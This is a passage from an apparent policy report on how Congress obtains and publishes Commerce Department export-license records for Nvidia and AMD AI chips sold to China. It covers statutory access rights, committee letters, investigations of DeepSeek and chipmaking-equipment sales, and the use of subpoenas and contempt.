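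A committee may not disclose anything a company submitted in confidence "unless the full committee determines" that keeping it secret is contrary to the national interest. The ban also applies to subcommittees and individual members. A subcommittee chair can obtain a license record but needs the full committee's permission to publish it, and a ranking member who wants to publish one needs votes from the majority party.

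Congress attached no penalty to the ban, and the Constitution makes it hard for anyone outside Congress to enforce. The Speech or Debate Clause bars lawsuits and prosecutions over what members do as legislators. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Supreme Court held the next year that the clause protected him for this, though not for arranging private publication. Warren could probably have described the H200 license in a Senate speech without legal risk. The Senate could still have disciplined her, and BIS would have had an excuse to share less the next time.

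### If BIS refuses

ECRA sets no deadline for answering a request and provides no remedy if BIS ignores one. A committee majority can subpoena the records, but a ranking member would have to sue and show a concrete injury to establish standing. In *Raines v. Byrd*, the Supreme Court found that six members of Congress who sued had not shown such an injury.

The closest comparison is 5 U.S.C. 2954, another law that lets a minority of legislators demand information. Seven members of the House oversight committee, or five members of its Senate counterpart, can require an executive agency to submit information on any matter within the committee's jurisdiction. Members have sued agencies to enforce it several times, with little success. In 2002 a federal judge in California ordered Commerce to give House Democrats adjusted population figures from the 2000 census, but an appeals court later vacated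 the order.

The most important case began in 2017, when Democrats on the oversight committee asked the General Services Administration, which manages federal property, for records about the Washington hotel that Donald Trump's company ran in a leased government building. The agency refused, and the members sued. A district judge dismissed the case in 2018 for lack of standing. In December 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington revived it by two votes to one, in *Maloney v. Murphy*.

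The two judges in the majority distinguished *Raines*, where the plaintiffs had complained of a loss of political power that every member of Congress shared. The oversight committee members had asked for specific information that a statute entitled them to, and the agency had refused, much as it might refuse a citizen's request under the Freedom of Information Act. Courts have long let people sue over that kind of refusal. The dissenting judge thought the members wanted the records for the House's work, so any injury belonged to the House.

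The Supreme Court agreed in May 2023 to hear the case, but the members dropped their suit the next month, and the Court vacated the appeals court's decision. After six years, no court had ruled on whether the agency had to comply. The vacated decision is also no longer binding precedent in Washington, where a suit against BIS would probably start.

Warren or Meeks would have one advantage over the oversight committee members, since ECRA gives the right to make the request to a single named officeholder. Their disadvantage is that the statute requires Commerce to make the records available "to a committee or subcommittee" when the chair or ranking member asks. A judge could conclude that the ranking member can request the records but the right to them belongs to the committee, so only the committee, acting through its majority, can sue for them. No court appears to have decided the point.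 The reasoning in *Maloney* would help a ranking member, but the present Supreme Court might not accept it.

### The requests of 2025 and 2026

On December 22, 2025, two weeks after Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales, Meeks and Warren demanded the records behind the decision. *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025), from Meeks's office, presented the demand in their letter to Kessler as a legal requirement. By then Nvidia had filed at least one application, a December 19 request to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

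The two lawmakers received information only after BIS had acted. Nvidia disclosed on February 25, 2026, that the administration had cleared a sale. In a statement published afterwards by the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, more than two months after their request, Meeks and Warren said they had "finally received information" about the first approval. BIS could not have provided a license before issuing it, but it did have Nvidia's December application, which was the record most likely to be useful while the decision was still open.

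Warren used the statute again on July 23, 2026, this time about chips for which BIS might not be requiring licenses. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration to Turn* (2026) describes her letter to Kessler about chip foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Huawei had used a shell company to order possibly millions of advanced chips from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule requiring foundries to presume that an advanced chip needs an export license unless they have carried out certain checks on the customer.

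The foundry rule relied on a worldwide license requirement in a different regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Warren argued that this announcement had removed the foundry rule's basis, and that a foundry could again make advanced chips for unvetted middlemen in third countries. Kessler had not confirmed that BIS was still enforcing the worldwide requirement. Warren demanded documents and information about the gap.

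The subject of this request shows a weakness in the right of access. Committees can ask for what exporters have submitted, but exporters apply only when they believe they need a license. If BIS stops enforcing a requirement, the applications stop too, and committees have much less to request. Warren also wanted to know what BIS was doing, which is a policy question, and the statute is less useful for getting answers to such questions than for getting documents.

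On July 29 Warren wrote to Lutnick and Kessler about reports that BIS had stopped issuing licenses on time and was otherwise failing in its mission. In that letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she cited the committee's oversight of how Commerce carries out ECRA. Neither BIS nor Warren appears to have published a reply to either July letter by December 5, 2026. BIS may have answered privately, and if it sent license records, Warren could not have released them without her committee's agreement.

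### Earlier releases

In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS licensing figures for suppliers of two Chinese companies on the Entity List, the telecommunications firm Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Reuters reported at the time that between November 2020 and April 2021 BIS had approved 113 licenses worth $61 billion for sales to Huawei and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for sales to SMIC. BIS had approved about 69 percent of the Huawei applications and more than 90 percent of those for SMIC.

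Those totals surprised people who thought the Entity List worked as a ban. Michael McCaul, the committee's senior Republican, had sought the data. Democrats held the majority, so the committee needed some of their votes to make the determination that ECRA requires. Commerce objected that an arbitrary snapshot of approvals risked politicizing the licensing process.

In 2024, BIS itself published a summary of licensing data, partly because the committee had asked for it. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the agency said it wanted to add context. A spokesperson for the committee's Republican leadership said BIS had also sent data it had not made public. When BIS publishes the data itself, the question of who may lift the secrecy doesn't arise, but the agency being scrutinized chooses what the public sees.

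According to the 2024 figures, BIS had approved most applications to supply Chinese companies on the Entity List. Export control lawyers and BIS itself said this was partly because companies tend not to apply when they expect a denial. A high approval rate in any of these releases may therefore result as easily from strict rules that discourage weak applications as from lenient officials.

### What the committee published in November 2026

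The 2021 figures were mostly totals for two companies. On November 19, 2026, Chairman Mast released tables that broke down sales of two chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, by buyer. Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 of these chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS had approved 879,868, or about 26 percent, across 21 license applications.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the larger approvals. The figures for Tencent and ByteDance each include one subsidiary that BIS approved to buy AMD chips.

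| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent (messaging and games) | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| ByteDance (video apps) | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba (online retail and cloud computing) | 75,000 | – | 75,000 |
| DiDi (ride hailing) | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou (video apps) | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu (internet search) | 43,000 | – | 43,000 |
| BYD (cars) | 4,000 | – | 4,000 |
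| Remaining approvals, by subtraction | | | 307,868 |
| All approvals | | | 879,868 |

The figure 75,000 appears seven times, which suggests that BIS capped each license at that number. It had received much larger requests. If BIS approved the 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent in response to the December application for 445,000, it granted about one-sixth of the chips requested.

Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein thought that approving about a quarter of the chips showed a functioning process, while Meeks said that BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The 26 percent figure cannot settle this disagreement because it counts chips, not applications, and an exporter that expects BIS to cut its request has a reason to ask for more than it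 needs. It is also unclear how much of the gap between requested and approved chips came from denials, reduced quantities or applications that BIS had yet to decide.

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD attracted the most attention because all four are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. They account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), former US official Chris McGuire called it "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the AI chips sent to China had gone to such companies. His percentage matches the approvals, but the records do not show that the chips were sent. Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, noted that some buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved their licenses, so officials could not have relied on those listings. Officials cannot make that argument about Tencent,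 which the Pentagon had listed in January 2025.

BIS marked the transactions "Approved, not shipped" in tables dated May 11, 2026, so the tables show only permissions as of that date. Shipments began later, and Nvidia had already stopped them by the time Mast published the tables. The tables don't show how many chips reached Alibaba. A reader would have to look for that elsewhere, such as in customs records or Nvidia's disclosures to investors. The tables also don't cover chips that may have traveled under later license amendments or through another country.

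They do not establish who would have handled some of the chips. The committee pointed to three firms that appeared on several Nvidia applications: Maginfra, New Matrix Information Technologies and Aivres Systems. It said public reports had raised questions about the risk that the firms would divert chips to other users. Inquisitr noted that The New York Times had found the offices of Maginfra and New Matrix empty and had linked both firms to companies sanctioned on national security grounds. Mast called those two "smuggling fronts" and fake companies. But he said it would be of tremendous concern "if BIS approved the sale", so even the chairman did not claim to know that it had. According to the committee, every Nvidia and AMD application rated the risk of diversion as low.

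The reasons for the decisions would matter more to a committee than the totals. To judge whether BIS had reviewed an application seriously, it would want the recommendations from Defense, State and Energy, the conditions on the license, and any intelligence about the buyer. A BIS spokesperson said that several agencies are consulted on decisions and that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals, so committee members may have seen more than the public did. Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) quotes the agency describing the figures as proof of its "long track record of transparency with Congress". That claim is less convincing given that Meeks and Warren waited more than two months for a partial answer to their December 2025 demand.

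Nvidia's shares closed 3.3 percent lower on the day of the release, and AMD's fell 7.7 percent. The tables may not explain all of these losses, because the whole market was down, with the Nasdaq losing 2.2 percent, and Nvidia was already in trouble over the Huang affair. Still, AMD's larger fall is the kind of commercial harm that companies cite when they argue for secrecy.

### Did the full committee vote?

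Public accounts conflict on whether the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to release the documents. Inquisitr reported that members voted on November 19 to make them public under ECRA, but gave neither a vote count nor a source. The committee's announcement said that Mast had "exercised his authorities" under the act and did not mention a vote. Neither did the Reuters and Associated Press reports. The committee would have had good reason to publicize a vote, especially as Meeks was also criticizing the approvals that day. It seems more likely that Mast acted on his own, although the announcement might have left out a vote to give him the credit.

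If the chair acted alone, he did so without authority under section 4820. The section lets a chair request records, but it leaves the decision to publish confidential material to "the full committee". That phrase was chosen to keep subcommittees from publishing on their own, so it can hardly mean the chair alone.

Mast could argue that the ban covers only information "submitted on a confidential basis", and that BIS wrote the tables itself. That argument is reasonably strong for the total number of chips that BIS approved. It is weaker for the quantities that Nvidia asked to sell and the names of its proposed buyers, because those facts came from Nvidia's applications, and copying them into a government table does not obviously make them less confidential. Commerce may instead have consented to the release, since the Secretary has a separate power to publish, but BIS did not say so.

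Nobody appears to have challenged the release in court. If Nvidia or AMD sued, they would have to overcome the Speech or Debate Clause, and the lawsuit would keep the story in the news without making the figures secret again.

The answer matters more for the next Congress, when Meeks is in line to chair the committee. If a chairman can publish license records on his own authority, Meeks will be able to publish anything BIS sends him, including the license he read in early 2026 and could not discuss. If the law requires a vote, he will need his party's members to vote together, which is a modest obstacle for a majority. The distinction would matter more in the Senate, where Scott would decide whether Warren's committee took up the question at all.

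### The annual report

Congress tried to make some of these requests unnecessary in August 2025 by passing Public Law 119-34, which created the yearly report on applications to supply certain foreign organizations. Members do not have to ask for the report, and an uninterested chair cannot prevent it. Section 4820's secrecy rule still covers the details, so the public does not automatically see them.

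The first report was due in August 2026, a year after the law took effect. Neither Commerce nor the committees appear to have announced its delivery by December 5. BIS could have delivered it in confidence, so the lack of an announcement does not prove that it missed the deadline. The chair or ranking member of either committee could confirm or deny delivery without disclosing anything confidential.

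Even if the report had been on time, it would probably have left out the H200 sales Congress was debating. The law covers only organizations that are in China or another country under a US arms embargo and are on either the Entity List or BIS's Military End-User List, which names foreign organizations that BIS regards as serving armed forces. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD appear to be on neither list. They are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but being on that list does not bring a company under the law.

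The report was reasonably designed to track large sales to companies on the Entity List, which the 2021 figures had shown BIS was approving. The H200 disputes concern a different group of buyers, large commercial companies that BIS has not put on its own lists and to which it was willing to license chips by the tens of thousands. Congress could bring many of them into the report by adding the Pentagon's list to the definition. A wider amendment could cover every license for an advanced AI chip bound for China, including licenses for sales to ByteDance and the other companies in Mast's tables that the committee did not identify as being on the Pentagon's list.

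## What have letters and investigative reports changed?

Any member of Congress can write to the Commerce Secretary, and any committee can publish its findings, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not have to act on either. Between January 2025 and October 2026, members of both parties wrote repeatedly to oppose selling Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China, and the administration allowed both. In April 2025 the administration did impose one restriction lawmakers had asked for, a license requirement for the H20, but three months later it told Nvidia it would grant the licenses. Lawmakers may also have influenced the conditions on H200 sales.

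The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party conducted the two main investigations. Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat in 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, jointly led both.

### DeepSeek and the H20 restriction

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that rivaled the leading American ones. DeepSeek claimed to have trained it for $5.6 million, far less than its American competitors spent (Claims Journal, 2025). On January 29 Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi sent a letter asking Michael Waltz, the national security adviser, to consider export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, which they believed DeepSeek had used extensively. Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China without a license. The letter also asked for tighter controls on shipments through countries such as Singapore (House Select Committee on China, 2025). Singapore accounted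 for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in a recent quarter, although most of the shipments behind that revenue went to users elsewhere.

Senators made similar requests of the president's nominees. On February 3, Warren and Hawley (2025), a Democrat and a Republican, asked Howard Lutnick to act quickly on export control failures if the Senate confirmed him as Commerce Secretary. Reuters (2025) reported that later that month Warren urged Jeffrey Kessler, the nominee to run BIS, to restrict the H20.

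The government did so on April 9, ten weeks after the letter to Waltz, when it told Nvidia that H20 exports to China would need a license because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected the requirement to cost it up to $5.5 billion that quarter, according to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a disclosure to investors.

The letters may have helped, but officials had other reasons to act. By the end of January, Bloomberg had reported that the administration was considering H20 restrictions, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). R1's success had alarmed the executive branch as well as Congress, and officials might well have restricted the chip without hearing from lawmakers.

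The Select Committee's report on DeepSeek, published on April 16, has a weaker claim to credit for the H20 ban. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025) stated in July that the ban had "closely followed the release of the Committee's report". Nvidia's filing shows that the ban came a week before the report. Officials may have known what the committee was finding, but the published report cannot have caused the decision.

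### What the DeepSeek investigation found

The House Select Committee on China's main conclusions in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) were that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, censored its answers, had very likely copied American models, and appeared to run on restricted Nvidia chips. The evidence for these conclusions was uneven. On copying, leading American AI companies told the committee they had "high confidence" that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The committee also found that the chatbot altered or suppressed 85 percent of its responses on politically sensitive topics, according to the law firm Mintz's summary, *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025).

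The evidence on chips, which mattered most for export licensing, was thinner. The House Select Committee on China wrote in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) that DeepSeek had "reportedly" used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may" have reached it in violation of export controls. The committee described tens of thousands of the chips as "currently" restricted. That would include any H20 that Nvidia had sold legally in March, before the restriction, so the number is weak evidence of how many chips were smuggled.

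The committee recommended more money for BIS, tighter controls, rewards for people who report export violations, and government preparation for sudden Chinese advances in AI. On the day of the report, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked Nvidia to provide, by April 30, lists of customers in China and other parts of Asia, its communications with DeepSeek, and any contracts with restricted Chinese organizations.

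Nvidia replied publicly that it followed the government's directions "to the letter". It said its Singapore revenue came from shipments to other places, including the United States and Taiwan, not China, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

Nvidia also gave the committee documents, which Moolenaar described in a January 28, 2026, letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on China, 2026). Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently on the H800, an older chip that Nvidia had designed to fall outside the first export limits. According to an internal Nvidia report, DeepSeek had trained its V3 model in only 2.788 million hours of H800 processor time. Nvidia had also proposed offering DeepSeek's model to business customers as a ready-made package.

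The documents showed that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek get more out of the chips it had, which the controls had not been written to stop. They did not settle whether DeepSeek had used smuggled chips. Moolenaar did not allege that Nvidia's help was illegal, and he acknowledged that DeepSeek had been on no American blacklist at the time and had looked like a civilian research lab. Researchers later found Chinese military procurement records that mentioned DeepSeek's models, and Moolenaar argued that Nvidia's failure to foresee this made any exporter's promise about civilian use hard to trust.

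### Chipmaking equipment

The second investigation concerned the machines that Chinese factories need to make their own chips. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi opened it in November 2024 with the House Select Committee on China's *Letter to Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers on Sales to China* (2024). Five companies make an estimated 80 to 85 percent of this equipment: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. All five cooperated, so the committee had the companies' own sales figures, which made its evidence much better than the evidence on DeepSeek's chips.

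The House Select Committee on China published the results in October 2025 in *Selling the Forges of the Future*. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in fiscal year 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. China provided 39 percent of the companies' combined revenue, and state-owned enterprises accounted for 69 percent of that Chinese revenue. The same five restricted companies were among each supplier's top 30 customers in China between 2022 and 2024. One was the chipmaker SMIC, which BIS had put on the Entity List in 2020 while continuing to license equipment sales to it.

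The committee did not allege that any of the companies had broken the law, and it did not investigate whether they had. Many of the sales were legal because the buyer was not yet on any list of restricted companies. The United States restricted three of the five shared customers (SwaySure, SiEn and Pengxinxu) only in December 2024, near the end of the period. In other cases the seller was outside the United States and faced looser rules. The committee concluded that restrictions on named buyers had failed, because a Chinese company could buy through a partner or new business that was not listed.

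The report made nine recommendations. The most important was to ban or require licenses for equipment sales to China as a whole, instead of restricting particular buyers. It also recommended that Japan and the Netherlands match American controls, and that American rules apply to foreign-made machines if those countries refused. Other proposals included automatic restrictions on the affiliates of listed companies, more resources for BIS, and a law to reward whistleblowers.

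The companies answered mainly in private. The committee showed each company the findings relevant to it at several stages and changed some after hearing the company's comments. It also quoted earlier public remarks by the companies' executives to argue that they could manage without sales to China. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, had said that if China could not buy the machines, the factories would be built elsewhere, perhaps after "a temporary hiccup".

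Shortly before the committee published its report, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. The committee welcomed the change with some reservations. After the report came out, BIS suspended the rule for a year. In a follow-up investigation in 2026, the House Select Committee on China found that China was still the largest market for chipmaking equipment.

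An earlier letter is more likely to have changed something. In October 2024, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi warned the Commerce Department that SwaySure, SiEn and Pengxinxu appeared to belong to a secret network of factories supplying Huawei. The government restricted all three about two months later, under President Biden. Officials had long been concerned about companies connected to the three, so the letter may only have added to a case they were already building. Still, the request was specific, and restricting three companies is a much smaller step for an agency than changing its policy toward a whole country.

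### The letters on the H20 reversal

When the administration reversed its curbs on H20 exports to China in July 2025, Bessent said the United States had used them as a bargaining tool in trade talks with Beijing (Export Compliance Daily, *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*, 2025). Lawmakers objected both to the sales and to the idea of trading away a national security restriction.

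Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick on July 18 and asked for a briefing by August 8. His letter, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), listed eight topics, including the standard for judging applications, the expected number of chips and their buyers, the reason for the reversal, and the precautions against military use. He also disputed the argument that the H20 was harmless because Nvidia sold better chips elsewhere. He said it should be compared with chips that Chinese companies could make in large numbers. Kessler had estimated that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, while American companies were on course to deploy more than 14 million.

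The July 27 letter from Krishnamoorthi and Meeks (House Select Committee on China Democrats, 2025) was mostly an accusation. It set no deadline and listed no questions for Lutnick to answer. At a hearing on June 12, Meeks had asked Kessler whether he had approved any export controls to gain leverage in trade negotiations. Kessler answered that controls rested on an assessment of national security and foreign policy interests. A month later, Bessent called the H20 restriction a "negotiating chip", and Lutnick said the administration had included the chips in a trade deal with China over magnets. Kessler's answer could still be accurate if the restriction began for security reasons and became useful in the talks later, but that would not explain why the security reasons had stopped mattering by July.

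Five Democratic senators, including Warren and Schumer, complained in a third letter that nobody had consulted Congress, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision to Allow H20* (2025).

None of this stopped the sales. Axios' *Trump draws GOP criticism on Nvidia AI chip deal* (2025) quotes Moolenaar's warning, after the administration confirmed the 15 percent deal in August, that the deal gave the government a reason to grant more licenses. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025) describes an alternative policy he sent Lutnick later that month. It would let American companies sell China chips only slightly better than those China could mass-produce, and the government would try to hold China's total AI computing power to 10 percent of America's. In December Trump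 decided to allow sales of the H200 too, a chip far better than the proposal would have permitted.

### The letters on the H200

Lawmakers had some warning this time, because newspapers reported in November 2025 that officials were discussing H200 sales. Warren and Senator Andy Kim wrote to Lutnick on December 3, and Trump announced his approval five days later. Most of the other letters came after the announcement.

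| Date | Writers | What they asked for | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 3, 2025 | Warren and Kim | Limits on sales of Nvidia's advanced chips to China | None |
| December 12 | Moolenaar | A briefing on the evidence and analysis behind the decision | January 15, 2026 |
| December 12 | Warren, Schumer, Kim and four other Democratic senators | Answers to 12 questions | December 19 |
| December 22 | Meeks and Warren | Licensing records, and a briefing before BIS approved any H200 license | January 12, 2026 |
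| January 14, 2026 | Moolenaar | A briefing on whether there was enough memory for American customers | January 25 |
| January 28 | Moolenaar | Guidance on keeping chips from military users, and a briefing | February 13 |

In the first letter, Warren and Kim noted that the Justice Department had just charged people with smuggling the same chips to China (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). The seven Democrats raised this again in a December 12 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). They asked how many H200s the administration planned to approve, which law allowed it to charge 25 percent, what position each department had taken, and whether Lutnick would license sales to DeepSeek.

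Moolenaar's letter of the same day (House Select Committee on China, 2025) was about Huawei. According to Bloomberg, White House officials had been impressed by a Huawei system that performed as well as a comparable Nvidia one. Moolenaar pointed out that Huawei needed more than five times as many chips to do this, and that TSMC in Taiwan and two South Korean companies had made the critical components. This was a serious answer to the administration's reasoning, but he asked only for a briefing on the decision and did not ask Lutnick to reverse it.

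It is unclear whether Commerce gave Moolenaar the briefings he requested. He does not mention one on the H200 decision in his letters of January 14 and January 28, although Commerce could have briefed him privately. The requests from Democrats had limited success. Meeks and Warren wanted a briefing before the first approval, but they received their information too late for that.

In their December 22 letter, Meeks and Warren complained that Kessler had approved exports of tens of thousands of advanced chips, worth an estimated $1 billion, to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in November, according to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks. They cited both countries' human rights records and close relations with China, but used the sales mainly as evidence of a pattern. They demanded records on H200 sales to China, and BIS had already approved the Gulf exports when they wrote.

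### Did the letters influence the terms of the H200 rule?

BIS's January 2026 rule made H200 sales to China easier, the opposite of what lawmakers had requested in their letters. But the seven senators had asked how Lutnick would put American buyers first, and the rule at least partly addressed that question by requiring a certification about American orders.

Moolenaar praised the requirement the day after BIS released it. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), he compared it to the GAIN AI Act, a bipartisan bill that would give American customers priority and that the senators had also cited. The bill is a more likely influence on the requirement than a month-old letter, because an administration that wanted to sell H200s had a reason to adopt part of the bill and weaken the case for passing the rest. The administration may also have wanted to protect American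 buyers for its own reasons.

Moolenaar then tried to use the certification to restrict sales. The H200 needs a type of high-speed memory that was in short supply and that Nvidia's newest chips also used. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Moolenaar argued that making the rest would take memory away from American customers. By May, BIS had approved fewer than 580,000 Nvidia chips for Chinese buyers. That was less than Nvidia's reported stock and so within the limit that Moolenaar's argument implied, though this may have been a coincidence.

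He was less successful on military users. On January 28 he told Lutnick that Commerce should enforce the rule rigorously even if that ended all H200 exports to China. BIS later approved sales to Tencent despite the company's place on the Pentagon's list.

Another change in 2026 is hard to trace to any letter. On May 31 Commerce issued guidance to close a gap through which companies might have sent advanced chips to Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad, according to the South China Morning Post. Warren and Kim criticized the department for leaving the gap open for a year and a half, but their statement came the next day, so it cannot have prompted the guidance.

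### Do letters build a record or replace action?

Supporters of letters can argue that they create a record members can use later. In July 2025, Meeks and Krishnamoorthi could challenge Kessler's testimony because Meeks had asked him a precise question in June. House members cited the July letter when they wrote about the 15 percent deal that September, as the copy from the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez shows. When the Select Committee joined a wider inquiry into Nvidia in November 2026, it already had company documents that it had obtained by request.

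Letters can also warn companies. After January 2026, any chipmaker helping a Chinese customer had reason to think that Congress might read its engineers' reports. It is hard to show that such warnings have changed companies' behavior. ASML and Tokyo Electron did sell slightly less to restricted Chinese companies in early 2025, a few months after the committee first wrote to them. But the figures cover only part of a year, and the United States had imposed new restrictions in the meantime.

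Some letters are meant to prevent a decision, and their effect is even harder to measure. In July 2026, Moolenaar and Representative George Whitesides, a Democrat, urged Lutnick not to let American companies buy Chinese memory chips (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick*, 2026). If Lutnick does not allow the purchases, the letter may have persuaded him, or he may never have intended to allow them.

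The case against letters is that they let lawmakers oppose a policy without using their powers. Moolenaar requested four briefings from Commerce in just over six months while the sales he opposed went ahead. Bills to tighten chip controls existed throughout, but in August 2025 Axios reported that no committee had taken up the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan anti-smuggling bill, and that an advocacy group was still pressing committee leaders for a hearing on the subject. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who had introduced a bill to ban AI exports to China, called the H20 decision "not my favorite thing" (Export Compliance Daily, *More Lawmakers Scrutinize Move to Allow H20 Chip Sales to China*, 2025).

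This criticism applies more to Republicans than to Democrats. Warren and Meeks could not schedule a hearing or bring up a bill, so they gave up few other opportunities by writing to Lutnick. Republicans controlled both chambers, and by writing letters they could disagree with the president without voting against him. Moolenaar had fewer options than other chairs because his committee cannot report bills.

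Lawmakers sometimes pursued legislation as well as letters. Mast introduced his chip sales bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, a week after the December 12 letters, Bloomberg Law reported. The House Select Committee on China addressed most of its 2025 recommendations to the executive branch, but in its 2026 follow-up it called on Congress to pass Mast's bill and the MATCH Act, according to the committee's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*. The MATCH Act would require the State and Commerce Departments to seek matching restrictions from allies and then close any remaining gaps themselves, much as the committee had recommended for chipmaking equipment in 2025.

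## What can hearings and subpoenas force into the open?

A committee can summon someone who doesn't answer its letter. Summoning works much better on a private company than on the Commerce Department. Courts will help Congress enforce a subpoena against a company, but enforcement against a cabinet secretary depends largely on an administration that may not want the secretary to testify. In the Nvidia inquiry of November and December 2026, the company's chief executive and general counsel sat for day-long interviews, and the general counsel described how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had drafted its conditions for H200 sales. As of December 5, neither Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick nor Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had publicly answered questions about that account.

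### From invitation to subpoena

Committees nearly always begin with an invitation. A witness who accepts may testify at a public hearing, where each member usually has about five minutes, or sit for a transcribed interview in private. Interviews suit complicated subjects better because questioners can follow up for hours. An interview is voluntary and the witness often takes no oath, although lying to a congressional investigation is a crime with or without one. A deposition is similar to an interview, except that the witness swears an oath and the committee can compel attendance.

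A committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1927, in a case about the Senate's attempt to question a banker whose brother had been attorney general. The questions must serve a legislative purpose. That is easy to show for chip licenses because Congress wrote the export control law and has bills pending to change it.

If the witness still refuses, Congress has three ways to enforce the subpoena.

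| Method | How it works | Against an Nvidia director | Against the Commerce Secretary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal contempt | The full House or Senate votes, and the US attorney in Washington prosecutes | Possible if the Justice Department agrees | The department would probably decline |
| Civil suit | A judge orders the witness to comply | The Senate has a statute for this, but the House has none | The Senate's statute excludes most official refusals |
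| Arrest by the chamber | The sergeant at arms detains the witness | Lawful, but unused since the 1930s | Very unlikely |

Criminal contempt carries one to twelve months in jail. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, served four months for defying a House subpoena about the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. He had left the White House years before the attack, and the Biden administration's Justice Department was willing to prosecute him.

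A civil suit is more useful when a committee wants information more than punishment. In 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue the head of Backpage, a classified advertising website that had withheld documents from a subcommittee, and a judge ordered him to produce them. The Senate could use the same procedure against Nvidia's directors. *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) reports that Scott and Warren, the leaders of Senate Banking, signaled on December 3 that they were open to subpoenaing the whole board.

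A criminal investigation can complicate Congress's efforts to get testimony. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* that the Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness. An individual who fears prosecution can refuse to answer under the Fifth Amendment. A committee can overcome that refusal if two-thirds of its members vote to seek immunity for the testimony, but this may ruin a later trial. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress with immunity, and an appeals court set aside his convictions in 1990 because his testimony might have influenced the witnesses against him.

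### Why a cabinet secretary is harder to compel

The Supreme Court recognized executive privilege in 1974 but ordered President Nixon to give up his White House tapes, because prosecutors needed them for a criminal trial. A Senate committee also sought some of the tapes, but an appeals court ruled against it the same year because it had not shown that they were critical to its work.

Executive privilege is strongest for advice to the president. If Lutnick discussed H200 sales with Trump, he would have a good argument for keeping the conversation private. Emails between Kessler and Nvidia's lawyers would be much harder to withhold, because Nvidia is outside the government and has its own interest in the decision. Privilege is also a better reason for an official to decline a question than to skip a hearing. The Justice Department has argued that a president's closest White House advisers do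 not have to appear before Congress, but cabinet secretaries testify routinely.

If the Senate nevertheless held Lutnick in contempt, the statute would make it the US attorney's "duty" to take the case to a grand jury. Since 1984, however, the Justice Department has maintained that it need not prosecute an official who withholds information because the president has claimed privilege.

In July 2019 the House voted 230 to 198 to hold Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross and Attorney General William Barr in contempt for withholding documents about a proposed citizenship question on the 2020 census. President Trump had claimed privilege over the documents, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute. The House sued, but its oversight committee obtained many of the documents only after President Biden took office. In 1975 Commerce Secretary Rogers Morton withheld the Arab boycott reports but gave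 way after a single subcommittee vote. The penalty for contempt was much the same in both years, but Ross had a president willing to claim privilege.

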